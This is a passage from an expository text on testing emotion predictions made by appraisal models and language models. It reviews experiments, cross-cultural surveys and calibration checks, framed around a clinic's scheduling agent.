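Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used thousands of short descriptions of real events, which the people involved had rated on 23 appraisals. For each appraisal *a*, the researchers fitted a formula that estimates the rating *r* from the activations *x*:

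*r* = *v*·*x* + *b*

The list of weights *v* can be thought of as a direction, so that moving the activations along it should raise that appraisal. Many appraisals go together, though, and pushing along *v* might raise several at once. The researchers therefore removed the part of *v* that overlapped with the other appraisals' directions, which left a direction *z* for that appraisal alone. They then changed the activations while the model was reading:

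*x* → *x* + β *z* / |*z*|

Here β sets how hard the model is pushed. Pushing it towards "someone else caused this" made it answer "anger" for more of the events, and pushing it the other way made it answer "guilt" more often. Appraisal theory predicts both changes.

The researchers ran this test only on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and it worked only in the middle layers. The result also covers only events for which the model's emotion label matched the person's own, because the researchers had excluded the rest. They caution that appraisals and emotions may simply be correlated inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse.

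Such tests might also just detect emotional words, since many of the event descriptions in this research contain phrases like "I was devastated". For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 scenes without any emotion words. In one, a woman is at a kitchen table set for two, the coffee has gone cold, and a man's photograph stands by a small urn. In all six models Keeman tested, the activations perfectly distinguished these scenes from neutral ones. They indicated which of eight emotions a scene conveyed 1% to 7% less well than they did for ordinary descriptions, and the drop was smallest in the larger models. The models were therefore responding to more than emotional vocabulary. But a model could associate an urn with grief without representing what the woman has lost or whether she can do anything about it.

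Work on larger models has focused on emotions rather than appraisals. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these affect what the model writes. The paper objects that human emotions have no such uniform signature in the brain. That objection concerns whether the model has emotions, but the model wouldn't need emotions of its own to predict Dana's.

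### Reasoning or association

Researchers disagree about what a model does when it correctly predicts that someone will be angry. It may infer that the event blocks something the person wants and that someone else is to blame, or it may have learned that stories about cancelled plans usually contain the word "angry". These two processes produce the same prediction in familiar cases but different predictions when an unusual fact changes how the person would see the event.

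In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) argue that models mostly rely on association. They wrote 432 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person chooses whether to keep or break a promise, as in Split or Steal. The versions were set in that game, a business deal or a romance, and they varied in what each person chose, whether the main character thought the outcome fair, and whom that character held responsible. Four models then chose the character's most likely emotion from six options. Their answers matched appraisal theory's prediction between 52.0% and 57.9% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

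Fairness strongly affected the models' answers, but accountability had little effect. Anger should have been highest when a character who had kept the promise blamed the one who broke it, but stating whom the character blamed barely changed the models' predictions. Some models also predicted strong anger whenever the text called the outcome unfair, even if the character had won. Yeo and Jaidka compare this to quick, intuitive thinking in people, which relies on familiar associations and skips details.

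Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. They tested three small models and o3-mini, all well behind the two commercial models in *CAREBench*. The answers counted as correct came from theory, and no people took the test. In one set of stories that Gandhi and colleagues wrote, the emotion that theory predicted matched the majority's choice 41% of the time, while individual participants matched the majority 69% of the time. A model could therefore lose marks for answering as most people would. When one character breaks a promise, readers already know whom to blame, so people might also have ignored a sentence stating who was at fault.

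*CAREBench* tried to separate the two explanations by changing the appraisal while keeping the story the same. It used stories where the narrator and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint, as when the narrator blamed someone and the observer didn't. It gave each model the story with the narrator's written reasoning, then with the observer's, and checked whether the model's ratings changed as the human ratings did. The ratings from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen did so moderately or strongly on most appraisals, while EmoLLaMA's hardly changed.

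Llama and PsyLLM named negative emotions more accurately than the observers did, but their predictions changed only slightly when the reasoning changed. A model can evidently label emotions accurately without relying much on appraisals, so the clinic shouldn't choose a model by label accuracy alone.

The researchers acknowledge that the stronger models' responses don't settle the dispute. The reasoning they swapped was text, so if it included a statement that the boss acted on purpose, a model could predict "angry" by association, without understanding why blame matters. The experiment on activations avoids this problem because it changes no words, but Tak and colleagues ran it on one very small model. Nobody has yet shown by both methods that the same large model relies on appraisals.

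The clinic can still check whether the model takes account of blame, which is the part that matters for its own decisions. It could describe Dana's case to the model twice, changing only whether the manager had asked for volunteers before cancelling her leave, and avoiding words like "blame" or "unfair". If the model takes account of blame, it should predict less anger when the manager had asked for volunteers, but about the same sadness. If neither prediction changes, the predictions probably depend only on the cancelled wedding. The clinic would need to repeat the check for other facts that affect blame, such as how much notice Dana got and whether the manager had any choice, because a model that handles one of them correctly may still ignore the rest.

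## Testing predictions against what people feel

If the clinic's agent predicts that Dana will be angry when it cancels her leave, the clinic can check the prediction against appraisal theory, ask her colleagues how they think she would feel, or ask Dana. The prediction can match the theory and her colleagues' answers and still be wrong about how Dana feels.

### Four levels of evidence

Tests of emotion predictors differ in what the prediction has to match. The table ranks them from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

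| Evidence | What the prediction has to match | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with theory | The emotion that a theory assigns to the situation | Whether the theory is right |
| Agreement with observers | What other people think the person feels | Whether those people are right |
| Agreement with experiencers | What people report feeling about an event in their own lives | Whether the predictor works in advance, and for events the agent causes |
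| Correct prediction of reactions to the agent | What people report after the agent has done something to them | Losses that people don't notice or don't mention |

GAMYGDALA's village siege and the Affective Reasoner's football rule show only that these programs follow their theories. Thespian's judgments about who is to blame for a shooting match those of observers. Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model and Houlihan and colleagues' inverse-planning model, which scored 0.854, match observers' judgments about emotions. The predictions of Mazeika and colleagues' video models match people's reports of their own feelings, but only for short clips. Researchers have also compared EMA with people's reports of their own feelings, in experiments with games. They have compared language models with theory, with observers and, in *CAREBench*, with the people who lived through the events.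 Aylett and Louchart asked only whether the stories produced by double appraisal were interesting, so their study does not test it in any of these ways.

None of these predictors has yet forecast how people would react to its own decisions. That is harder than explaining a past event, because the agent has only a leave record to work from and Dana may also react to a program having made the decision.

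### EMA and a game of Battleship

Gratch and Marsella first tested EMA by comparing its responses with people's on a standard clinical questionnaire about stress and coping, which asks respondents how they would feel and what they would do as an imagined situation unfolds. *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* reports that EMA "did quite well" and identifies where it needed more work. But people who imagine a situation are predicting their feelings, so this test is weaker evidence than reports from people who are actually in one.

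The experiment in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion* put people in a real but mild situation. In Los Angeles, 107 people played Battleship, in which two players take turns guessing where the other has hidden ships on a grid. The players believed that their opponent was another volunteer and that up to $10 depended on the result. In fact the opponent worked for the researchers and fixed the result by watching the player's board through a hidden camera and controlling which shots hit. Players rated their emotions, their chance of winning and how much they wanted to win, each from 0 to 100. They did this at the start, again once one side was well ahead, and at the end.

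The researchers used the answers of 101 players to compare formulas for the strength of an emotion. In the general form of the approach that EMA takes, the strength of hope is

*a* × *U*^*p* × *P*^*q* + *b*

*U* is how much the player wants to win and *P* is the player's estimate of the chance of winning. The researchers chose *a*, *b*, *p* and *q* to fit the ratings. The formula for joy has the same form, while those for fear and sadness use 1 − *P* in place of *P*. The table compares this multiplying formula with one that adds *U* and *P*, using *r*², the share of variation each formula explains.

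| Emotion | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | 0.932 | 0.596 |
| Fear | 0.922 | 0.295 |
| Sadness | 0.829 | 0.685 |
| Joy | 0.801 | 0.766 |

A formula based on how much the chance of winning had just changed predicted people's ratings less accurately than guessing the average rating every time. This casts doubt on the earlier calculation of Dana's distress, which used this kind of formula. But the researchers point out that such formulas have worked well for simple gambles, where people learn the outcome all at once. A single message cancelling Dana's leave is more like one of those gambles, but if she had a week of warnings that her leave was in doubt, her situation would be more like Battleship, and the agent would do better to multiply utility by probability.

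In the best-fitting formula, sadness rose with roughly the cube of the chance of losing, so an even chance of losing would add about an eighth as much sadness as certain defeat. If the same is true of leave, a warning would make Dana much less sad than the cancellation itself, and an agent that relied on her calm response to the warning would badly underestimate how sad the cancellation would make her. Players also rated their anger, but the researchers fitted formulas only to the other four emotions, so the experiment provides little evidence about resentment.

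The same players' answers also tested EMA's account of coping. As EMA predicts, losing players came to care less about winning, and the drop was largest among those who had cared most. But the players who most wanted to win overestimated their chances only when they were winning, whereas EMA predicts that they would do so when losing, as wishful thinking. The first result is a reason for the clinic to ask Dana how much the wedding matters before it cancels anything. If it asks afterwards, she may already have come to care less as a way of coping.

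### The same appraisals in a different game

An agent could learn much faster if the details of an event affected emotions only through appraisals. It could then use what it learned from cancelled shift swaps to predict reactions to cancelled leave. Gratch, Cheng and Marsella tested this idea in *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis* with two games that look different but have the same structure. Battleship players think hard about where to shoot, while MouseWars players click as fast as they can to improve their odds of moving a mouse towards their goal. The researchers secretly scripted both games so that players started level, went ahead and then lost their lead. Battleship had 49 players and MouseWars had 78, and none of them played for money.

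| Change in average rating (out of 100) | Hope, Battleship | Hope, MouseWars | Joy, Battleship | Joy, MouseWars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start to being ahead | +10.3 | +8.2 | +7.6 | +11.9 |
| From being ahead to level again | −15.9 | −8.5 | −11.1 | −7.4 |
| From the start to level again | −5.6 | −0.3 | −3.5 | +4.6 |

Hope and joy rose and fell together in both games, as EMA predicts. None of the differences in the last row is statistically significant, and Gratch and colleagues conclude that players felt the same at the two points where the scores were level. But with samples this small, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Hope in Battleship ended 5.6 points below where it began, a drop more than half as large as the rise that the researchers accepted as real.

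The players also appraised the two level points differently. By the second, they thought their chances were slightly worse but cared more about winning. In MouseWars, their estimate of their chances fell from 67% to 61% while the importance of winning rose from 63 to 69, so utility multiplied by probability stayed at about 42. Hope also stayed the same. In Battleship, the product rose from about 37 to 42, but average hope fell. Multiplying averages is only a rough check, but it suggests that the games support the hypothesis less clearly than the conclusion implies. The games also tested only hope and joy, in contests where nobody had been wronged.

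### Naming an emotion from its appraisals

A much larger test did include anger and guilt. *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* (Scherer and Meuleman, 2013) analysed 5,969 people's sessions with an expert system on a public website. Each person described an event that had caused a strong emotion, chose one or two labels for the emotion from a list of 13, and then answered 25 questions about how they had appraised the event.

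The system holds a prototype for each emotion, which is the set of answers that Scherer's theory predicts. It measures the distance between the person's answers and prototype *i* as

*d*ᵢ = Σ *w*ⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ|

Here *x*ⱼ is the person's answer to question *j*, *p*ᵢⱼ is the answer the theory predicts for emotion *i*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight the theory gives the question. The system leaves out questions on which the theory makes no prediction for that emotion. Its first guess is the emotion with the smallest distance.

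The system's first guess matched one of the person's labels in 51% of cases, against about 15% for random guessing. Scherer and Meuleman also report that users thought the diagnosis completely wrong in only 10% of cases. That figure is much weaker evidence, because 79% of the 2,641 people whose labels matched neither of the system's two guesses still called the result partly right or close. People evidently find it easy to agree with a plausible description of their feelings. If the clinic showed Dana the agent's forecast and asked whether it was right, she might agree even if it was wrong.

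The system was poor at recognising anger. When people chose a label from the anger family (rage, irritation, contempt or disgust), the system chose that family in 37% of cases and the distress family, which includes sadness and fear, in 58%. It recognised only 5% of cases of shame or guilt. Language models in *CAREBench* also missed many cases of anger.

In *The Cognitive Emotion Process*, Israel (2020) reanalysed a slightly larger set of the same data. She merged the 25 questions into 16 appraisals and calculated new prototypes from half of the cases, then tested several methods on the other half.

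| Method | Correct emotion | Correct family |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing according to how common each emotion is | 17.9% | 43.6% |
| Prototypes, with the theory's weights | 27.1% | 62.4% |
| Prototypes, with equal weights | 37.1% | 73.9% |
| Prototypes, with weights learned from the data | 40.2% | 76.9% |
| Random forest, a general machine-learning method | 52.3% | 80.8% |

Predictions were less accurate with the theory's weights than without any weights. The results therefore give more support to the theory's broad claim that appraisals predict emotions than to its claims about which appraisals matter most. Israel treats the random forest as a rough upper limit on what anyone could predict from these answers. The random forest identified the correct emotion only about half the time, even though it used people's own accounts of how they saw the event. The clinic's agent would also have to guess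 Dana's appraisals. It is much more likely to predict the right family of emotions than the exact emotion, and the family is enough for most of its decisions.

### Evidence from many studies

*Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions*, a meta-analysis of 309 studies, found that anger had an average correlation of .37 with holding someone else responsible and −.39 with thinking the situation fair. Holding someone else responsible had almost no correlation with anxiety (.05), fear (.07) or guilt (−.01), so it can help an agent tell anger from other unpleasant emotions. Surprisingly, only three results concerned the link between anger and whether someone had acted on purpose, and their average correlation of .08 was not significant.

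The correlations also varied widely between studies. A new study could find a correlation between anger and other people's responsibility anywhere from about zero to .7, based on a rough calculation from the reported spread, so the clinic can't assume that the average applies to its own nurses.

Most such studies ask people about events long past. Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, avoided this by asking 33 people to record their appraisals and emotions nine times a day for two weeks. The links that Smith and Lazarus had predicted still appeared. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* examined whether people's appraisals in one report predicted how their feelings had changed by the next. People who thought they could cope with an event, or expected things to improve, tended to feel better afterwards.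 Unexpectedly, people who thought someone else had caused the event also tended to feel better. People who blame someone may feel angry at the time and somewhat relieved later, which is a reason to ask Dana more than once.

### Why results look better than they are

Studies of recalled events usually include only events that caused an emotion. Everyone in the Geneva data had chosen a memorable experience, perhaps one that would make a good test case, so the system never had to distinguish an upsetting event from one that left people indifferent. The clinic's agent has to do this all the time, because most schedule changes upset nobody.

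Another problem is that when the same person rates the appraisals and names the emotion, the word may influence the ratings. Someone who has just chosen "rage" may say that another person was to blame because blame is part of what the word means. Scherer and Meuleman can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because people described the event in detail before choosing a label. They also argue that if people had only been reporting what the words mean, the theory should have matched the words' meanings better than it matched the reports. It matched the reports slightly better, with an average correlation of .54 compared with .52 for the meanings, but that difference is too small to settle the question. The reports matched the words' meanings (.63) more closely than they matched the theory.

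The choice of emotion labels also affects results. The Geneva list had no embarrassment, envy or gratitude, and offered "rage" and "irritation" but not plain "anger". A person whose emotion was missing had to pick the nearest word. Most people also picked two labels, which gave the system two chances to be right.

Averaging can turn a weak predictor into an apparently excellent one. Suppose a formula explains 16% of the variation in individuals' fear and the rest is chance. If researchers average the ratings of 25 people for whom the formula makes the same prediction, the chance variation shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its size. The formula then explains

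0.16 / (0.16 + 0.84/25) = 83%

of the variation between averages. The impressive figures for Battleship come from averages of this kind. The researchers divided players into four groups by how much they wanted to win, and fitted each formula to the groups' average ratings at five stages of play. The results support the shape of EMA's formula, but they can't tell the clinic how accurately it would predict one nurse's fear.

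### How well people forecast feelings

Many of the tests so far rely on observers' ratings, which are easy to collect but are a good standard only if people are good at judging feelings. Players who watched their partners by webcam were often wrong about how those partners felt, and forecasting a feeling is probably harder than recognising one.

People misjudge even their own future feelings. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and for how long, a tendency the two call the impact bias. In one of their studies, young academics expected to be much less happy for years if they failed to get a permanent post. Academics who had failed to get one were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

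Some of this bias may come from how researchers word their questions. Linda Levine and colleagues noticed that many studies asked people how they would feel about an event and later asked how they felt in general. When both questions were about the event, people forecast the strength of their feelings fairly well. The clinic should therefore use the same wording before and after the event.

People often start from their own feelings when they predict someone else's. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked visitors to a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and so were probably thirsty, were more likely to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger would. Similarly, a manager who has just come back from holiday might underestimate how much Dana needs hers.

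A model that learns from observers could therefore predict that Dana will be miserable for months when in fact she will only be angry for a week. Dana's own forecast is probably better than her colleagues', because she knows about the wedding, but she could also be wrong. The clinic can only find out how she feels by asking her afterwards.

### A test for the clinic's agent

The clinic can test the agent's forecasts before letting it decide anything. For a few months, managers draw up the schedule as usual while the agent records a forecast for each person that a change will affect. It estimates the chance that the person will feel no, mild or severe distress, and predicts whom they are likely to blame. Nobody can edit the forecasts afterwards. If the agent acted on its forecasts from the start, it would avoid the actions it expected to hurt people, and the clinic would never learn which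 of those warnings were false alarms.

Someone other than the manager who made the change then asks staff how they feel, without showing them the forecast. The questions should let people answer in their own words or say that they felt nothing, and should ask separately about distress, blame and what the person lost. The clinic should ask more than once. *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions* reports that appraisals were the main predictor of how intense an emotion was, but that how people regulated it mattered just as much as appraisals for how long it lasted. Dana might answer once when she hears the news and again a week after the wedding. If she doesn't answer, the clinic should record her reaction as unknown, since an angry nurse may be the least willing to fill in a form.

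The clinic next checks calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as forecast. Of 50 changes that the agent gave a 10% chance of causing severe distress, about five should have caused it. If 12 did, the agent is underestimating severe distress. Its forecasts of mild distress could still be accurate, so the clinic has to check each level of severity separately. Calibration isn't enough either. If 5% of all changes cause severe distress, an agent that gives every nurse a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish Dana from the colleague who was only using up her allowance.

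The clinic therefore also needs to count the severe cases the agent missed. Suppose the trial covers 200 changes, 10 of which caused severe distress.

| | Severe distress | No severe distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent predicted severe distress | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent did not predict it | 5 | 185 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The agent was right in 190 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 95%, but it missed five of the ten people who were severely distressed. A program that never predicted severe distress would have had the same accuracy and missed all ten.

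Suppose the clinic makes the agent more sensitive, so that it catches nine of the ten severe cases but raises 30 false alarms. Its accuracy falls to 84.5%, because it is now right about 169 of the 200 changes (9 + 160). If a false alarm leads to nothing more than a phone call from a manager, the less accurate version is clearly better.

Ten severe cases are also too few for a firm conclusion. An agent that caught five of the ten might catch anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of severe cases in the long run. To estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, the clinic would need around 100 severe cases. With one severe case in every 20 changes, it would have to follow up about 2,000 changes. A small clinic would therefore have to pool its results with other clinics or keep a person in charge of the decisions that could hurt someone badly.

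## Checking predictions across cultures

A trial at Dana's clinic would show how well the agent predicts the feelings of the nurses there. The agent could still do badly at a clinic in another country, or with a colleague of Dana's who grew up abroad. *CAREBench*, the fullest test of language models, doesn't settle this because it recruited only people in Britain and the United States.

A prediction can fail in another culture for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix: people may appraise the same event differently, make the same appraisals but feel a different emotion, or feel the same emotion but show or name it differently.

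| What differs | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The appraisal | One nurse thinks that cancelling approved leave breaks a promise, while another thinks any employer may do it | Find out what people expect of an employer, and correct the predicted appraisals |
| The emotion that follows | Two nurses both blame the manager, but one is mostly angry and the other mostly sad | Relearn the link between appraisals and emotions from local people's reports of their own feelings |
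| How people show or name the emotion | Two nurses are equally angry, but one complains and the other says it's fine | Change how the clinic asks about feelings, and check the translation of emotion words |

The wrong fix can make the agent worse. If a nurse says she doesn't mind having her leave cancelled but is angry about it, and the clinic retrains the agent on her polite answers, the agent will learn to predict that cancelling her leave does not upset her.

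### The 37-country survey

The largest body of evidence comes from a survey that ran from 1984 to 1992. Researchers asked 2,921 students in 37 countries to recall recent times when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. For each event, the students answered the same appraisal questions, such as whether they had expected it, whether it was unfair, who was responsible, and whether people they knew would call the behaviour immoral.

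Scherer (1997), in *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, grouped the countries into six regions and calculated a profile of each emotion in each region, made up of the average answers to eight questions. The profiles were similar across regions, with an average correlation of .80. The correlation was highest for joy (.99) and lowest for disgust (.61), with anger at .87. Latin America and Africa differed most from the rest. Their profiles correlated .71 on average with those of other regions, compared with .85 for the remaining four.

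A high correlation doesn't rule out differences in overall level, and these were sizeable. Scherer's *The Role of Culture in Emotion-Antecedent Appraisal* (1997) reports that respondents in Africa tended to judge events as more unfair, more immoral and more often due to outside causes, while those in Latin America tended to judge them as less immoral. The table shows these differences for anger and sadness, in standard deviations from the average for all emotions and regions.

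| Region | Anger: unfair | Anger: immoral | Sadness: unfair | Sadness: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern and central Europe | 0.44 | 0.21 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mediterranean | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| English-speaking New World | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Latin America | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.42 |
| Asia | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| Africa | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The African students rated the events that made them sad as more unfair than northern and central Europeans rated the events that made them angry. A program that learned from the Europeans to treat unfairness as a sign of anger would therefore mistake much of the Africans' sadness for anger. The anger profiles for Latin America and Africa correlate at about .77 across the eight questions but differ by 0.72 standard deviations on immorality, so an agent could get the overall pattern of ratings right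 and still badly misjudge how immoral people consider an event.

Such a misjudgement matters because, in the same survey, people's feelings were more intense and lasted longer when they thought the event was unjust (Mikula, Scherer and Athenstaedt, 1998, *The Role of Injustice in the Elicitation of Differential Emotional Reactions*).

The survey can't show why the regions differed. The African students rated their anger events as less expected than students in any other region did, so they weren't simply giving high ratings to every question. But each student recalled a different event, so those in Africa may have judged similar events more harshly, or they may have suffered worse injustices. An agent would have to learn new appraisals in the first case, but might only need accurate facts about what had happened in the second.

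The regional labels also refer to narrow samples. "Africa", for example, means students at universities in countries such as Nigeria, Malawi and Zambia. Scherer notes that students at big-city universities are often fairly Westernised, which may have hidden larger cultural differences, and that the results apply only to "modern mass societies".

### The same stories in Tonga and Germany

An experiment can avoid differences in events by giving everyone the same ones. Bender, Spada and colleagues (2007), in *Anger in a Just World?*, gave two short stories to 134 secondary-school students in Germany and 67 in Tonga, a Polynesian kingdom. In one story, an opponent fouls John as he tries to score, the referee lets play continue, and John's team loses. In the other, which is close to Dana's case, Tina's mother agrees to let her go to a performance if she gets a good mark in mathematics, but refuses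 after Tina gets it.

The researchers expected Tongans to blame the other person less, for two reasons. Tongans tend to see themselves more as members of a group, which draws attention to circumstances and shared responsibility. They also believe more strongly that people generally get what they deserve, which makes an injustice look smaller and the victim more at fault. Questionnaires confirmed both differences between the two groups of students. The table gives each group's average ratings of the stories, from 0 to 4. All the differences are statistically significant.

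| Rating | Germany | Tonga |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the event was | 3.45 | 2.90 |
| Responsibility of the other person | 3.43 | 2.40 |
| Responsibility of John or Tina | 0.59 | 1.37 |
| Responsibility of circumstances | 1.21 | 2.12 |
| Anger | 3.56 | 3.20 |
| Guilt | 0.55 | 1.96 |
| Sadness | 2.60 | 3.19 |

The Tongan students blamed the other person much less and expected slightly less anger, but they expected more sadness and far more guilt. An agent that measured harm by predicted anger would therefore underestimate how much the broken promise hurts Tina in Tonga.

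Anger also fell less than blame. The Tongan rating for the other person's responsibility was 70% of the German one, while the rating for anger was 90%. The earlier calculation for Dana multiplies distress by accountability, so it would have predicted a drop in anger of at least 30%. Blame seems to have had less effect on anger than that formula implies, although ratings on a five-point scale don't support exact arithmetic and German anger was already near the maximum.

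*Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany*, a later experiment by Bender and colleagues, found that the severity of the damage contributed more to anger than blame did in both countries, and that this difference was greater in Tonga. In four of the six stories, Tongans expected more sadness than anger. The two countries therefore seem to differ in how appraisals lead to emotions, as well as in the appraisals themselves.

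In both experiments, students answered questions about characters in stories, so the results compare their ideas about emotion more directly than their emotions. The experiments also can't separate the effects of group membership and belief in a just world, because the Tongan students scored higher on both.

### The universalist and cultural readings

Universalists think that people everywhere ask much the same appraisal questions and that the answers lead to much the same emotions. They think culture affects what happens to people, what they want and what they consider fair. The survey fits this view well, because the emotions had similar profiles in regions with very different languages and religions. Most of the 2007 experiment fits it too. Tongans blamed others less and were less angry, and they blamed themselves and circumstances more and expected more guilt and sadness, as appraisal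 theory predicts.

People who favour the cultural reading can reply that the survey's method partly produced its result. The survey gave students an emotion word and asked for a matching event, so similar profiles may show only that translators found words with similar meanings. About 30% of answers to the question on immorality were "not applicable", which suggests that some questions didn't suit the events people had in mind. The different weight of blame in Tonga is even harder for universalists to explain.

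If the universalists are right, an agent used in a new culture can keep its rules for turning appraisals into emotions and learn only how local people appraise events. Otherwise it also needs new rules. The clinic could test this by fitting a formula that predicts emotions from appraisals to data from nurses in one country, then applying it to nurses' own appraisals in another. If the formula worked equally well in both, the agent would need to correct only its predicted appraisals. The evidence so far suggests that the formula would work less well in the second country but would still be useful, particularly for telling pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

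### How language models do in six countries

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, tested whether language models can allow for such differences. Their benchmark has 400 questions of the form "How would you feel if...?" about everyday situations involving topics such as family, religion, food and work. At least five people in each of six countries chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion, and the majority's choice became that country's label for the question.

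Any two countries had the same label for only 29% (Germany and India) to 55% (Germany and the United Arab Emirates) of the situations. Even 55% overstates how alike people's feelings were, because 87% of the labels in Germany and 58% in the United Arab Emirates were "neutral". If the two countries' labels had been unrelated, both would still have been neutral about half the time (0.87 × 0.58 = 0.50).

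The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the majority's label when the researchers asked in English, with and without a sentence such as "You live in Germany".

| Country | Country not named | Country named | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 60% | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Germany | 46% | 51% | 5 |
| Ethiopia | 48% | 54% | 6 |
| India | 37% | 40% | 3 |
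| Mexico | 63% | 64% | 1 |

Naming the country helped GPT-4 a little. The paper's text reports a gain of 21 points when the researchers asked GPT-4 in Hindi, but its tables give 40% with the country named and 41% without. Naming the country lowered accuracy for some models. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, fell from 41% to 20% for the United Arab Emirates.

These scores are out of date, because the models are from 2023 and 2024. They were also poor. The best result for Germany was 72%, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 87%. One error involved parents who arrange a marriage without their child's input. Most people in the United States and the Emirates chose anger, while most in the other four countries chose neutral. GPT-4 predicted anger for all six, even when the country was named.

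The disagreement between countries does not depend on the age of the models, but its cause is unclear. German participants may have appraised the situations as less important, felt less emotion about them, or kept emotion words for stronger feelings. The benchmark records only the chosen label, so a developer can't use it to determine which of these three explanations to correct for.

### Shame, guilt and anger in Chinese events

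Testing predictions against people's own emotions requires descriptions of real events. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) used 5,250 descriptions from the 37-country survey, 350 from each of 15 countries. They asked six models from 2024 which of the seven emotions each event would cause. The correct answer was the emotion the survey had asked the student to recall.

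GPT-4o was right for 74% of all events but only 62% of those from China, the lowest of any country. It did best on events from Austria and Malawi, at 80% each. Malawi's score counts against the explanation that models fail wherever they have seen less text. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did at least as well on Malawi as on the United States.

Turdubaeva and Lee give examples of how GPT-4o misread the Chinese events. The last column below shows its answers when they told it to respond as a person from the United States.

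| Event | Student's emotion | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failing an exam because of laziness | Shame | Guilt |
| Saying something in public that the student should not have said | Guilt | Shame |
| Being sexually assaulted on a bus while people laughed | Anger | Fear |
| Being insulted in front of parents, who believed the people insulting the student | Anger | Sadness |

They attribute the first error to culture, because the student was concerned with how others would see the failure, while the model treated it as a private moral fault. But shame and guilt are hard to separate even with much better information. When Scherer gave a statistical classifier people's own appraisals from the survey, it labelled 32.5% of shame events as guilt and only 22.6% as shame. The model also made the opposite mistake on the second event. Some of its errors probably come from the overlap between the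 two emotions, and others from short descriptions that lost detail in translation.

Missed anger is a more serious problem for an agent that needs to know when it has wronged someone, because an agent that mistakes anger for sadness would offer comfort when the person wants an apology. Across all 15 countries, GPT-4o recognised only half of the anger events. It recognised 89% of the sad events, partly because it chose sadness too often, and only 56% of its sadness answers were right.

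### Expecting people to be too friendly

The third kind of evidence concerns how people express emotions. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave six language models a survey that 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had already answered. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The survey includes emotions that psychologists call "engaging", which tie people to others (such as friendly feelings, shame and guilt), and "disengaging", which assert the individual (such as pride, anger and frustration).

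Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. All six models predicted stronger engaging emotions for both groups, so they were right about Latin Americans and wrong about European Americans. They particularly exaggerated warm feelings such as friendliness. The researchers suggest that companies may have trained the models to be agreeable, which could affect the models' predictions of how other people behave. The models were trained on a great deal of text by and about European Americans, so adding more text from a culture may not be enough to correct this kind of error.

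The models also gave much less varied answers than people. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured variety by the effective number of points used on the scale:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at point *i*. *N* is 6 if all six points are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. For the United States, *N* averaged 4.94 for people and 2.79 for the models, and for Mexico it averaged 5.26 and 3.3. A model that takes on a national persona therefore answers more like one typical citizen than like a population. Making the models' answers more random did not reliably bring them closer to people's. Qwen 3's answers, for example, became more varied but less accurate.

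### How well the usual repairs work

The easiest fix is to give the model a label for the country each event comes from, but the evidence that this helps is weak. GPT-4 made only small gains. When Turdubaeva and Lee gave DeepSeek-V3 the labels, its accuracy on Chinese events stayed at 63%.

Giving models a persona does little better. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Chinese person raised its accuracy on Chinese events from an average of 62% across all personas to 67%, but the same instruction lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy from an average of 55% to 52%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy varied only from 72% to 75% across personas, compared with 62% to 80% across the countries the events came from.

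Models can predict less accurately when asked in the local language than in English. GPT-4 matched Ethiopian labels 54% of the time in English and 29% in Amharic, perhaps because Amharic is rare in training text. But Spanish is common in training text, and all six models in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study still matched the human patterns better when the questions about Mexicans and Chileans were in English. A clinic in Mexico should therefore test its agent's predictions in both Spanish and English, whatever language the agent uses with staff.

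Local annotators can correct mistakes about customs that an outsider would miss. They are still observers, though, and a majority vote hides how much they disagree. Suppose 40% of people in a country would be angry about an event and 60% would feel nothing in particular. A panel of five people chosen at random would label the event "neutral" 68% of the time, and an agent trained on that label would expect nobody to be angry. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that majority votes exclude minority views. A developer should keep every annotator's answer, so the agent can learn to predict a 40% chance of anger.

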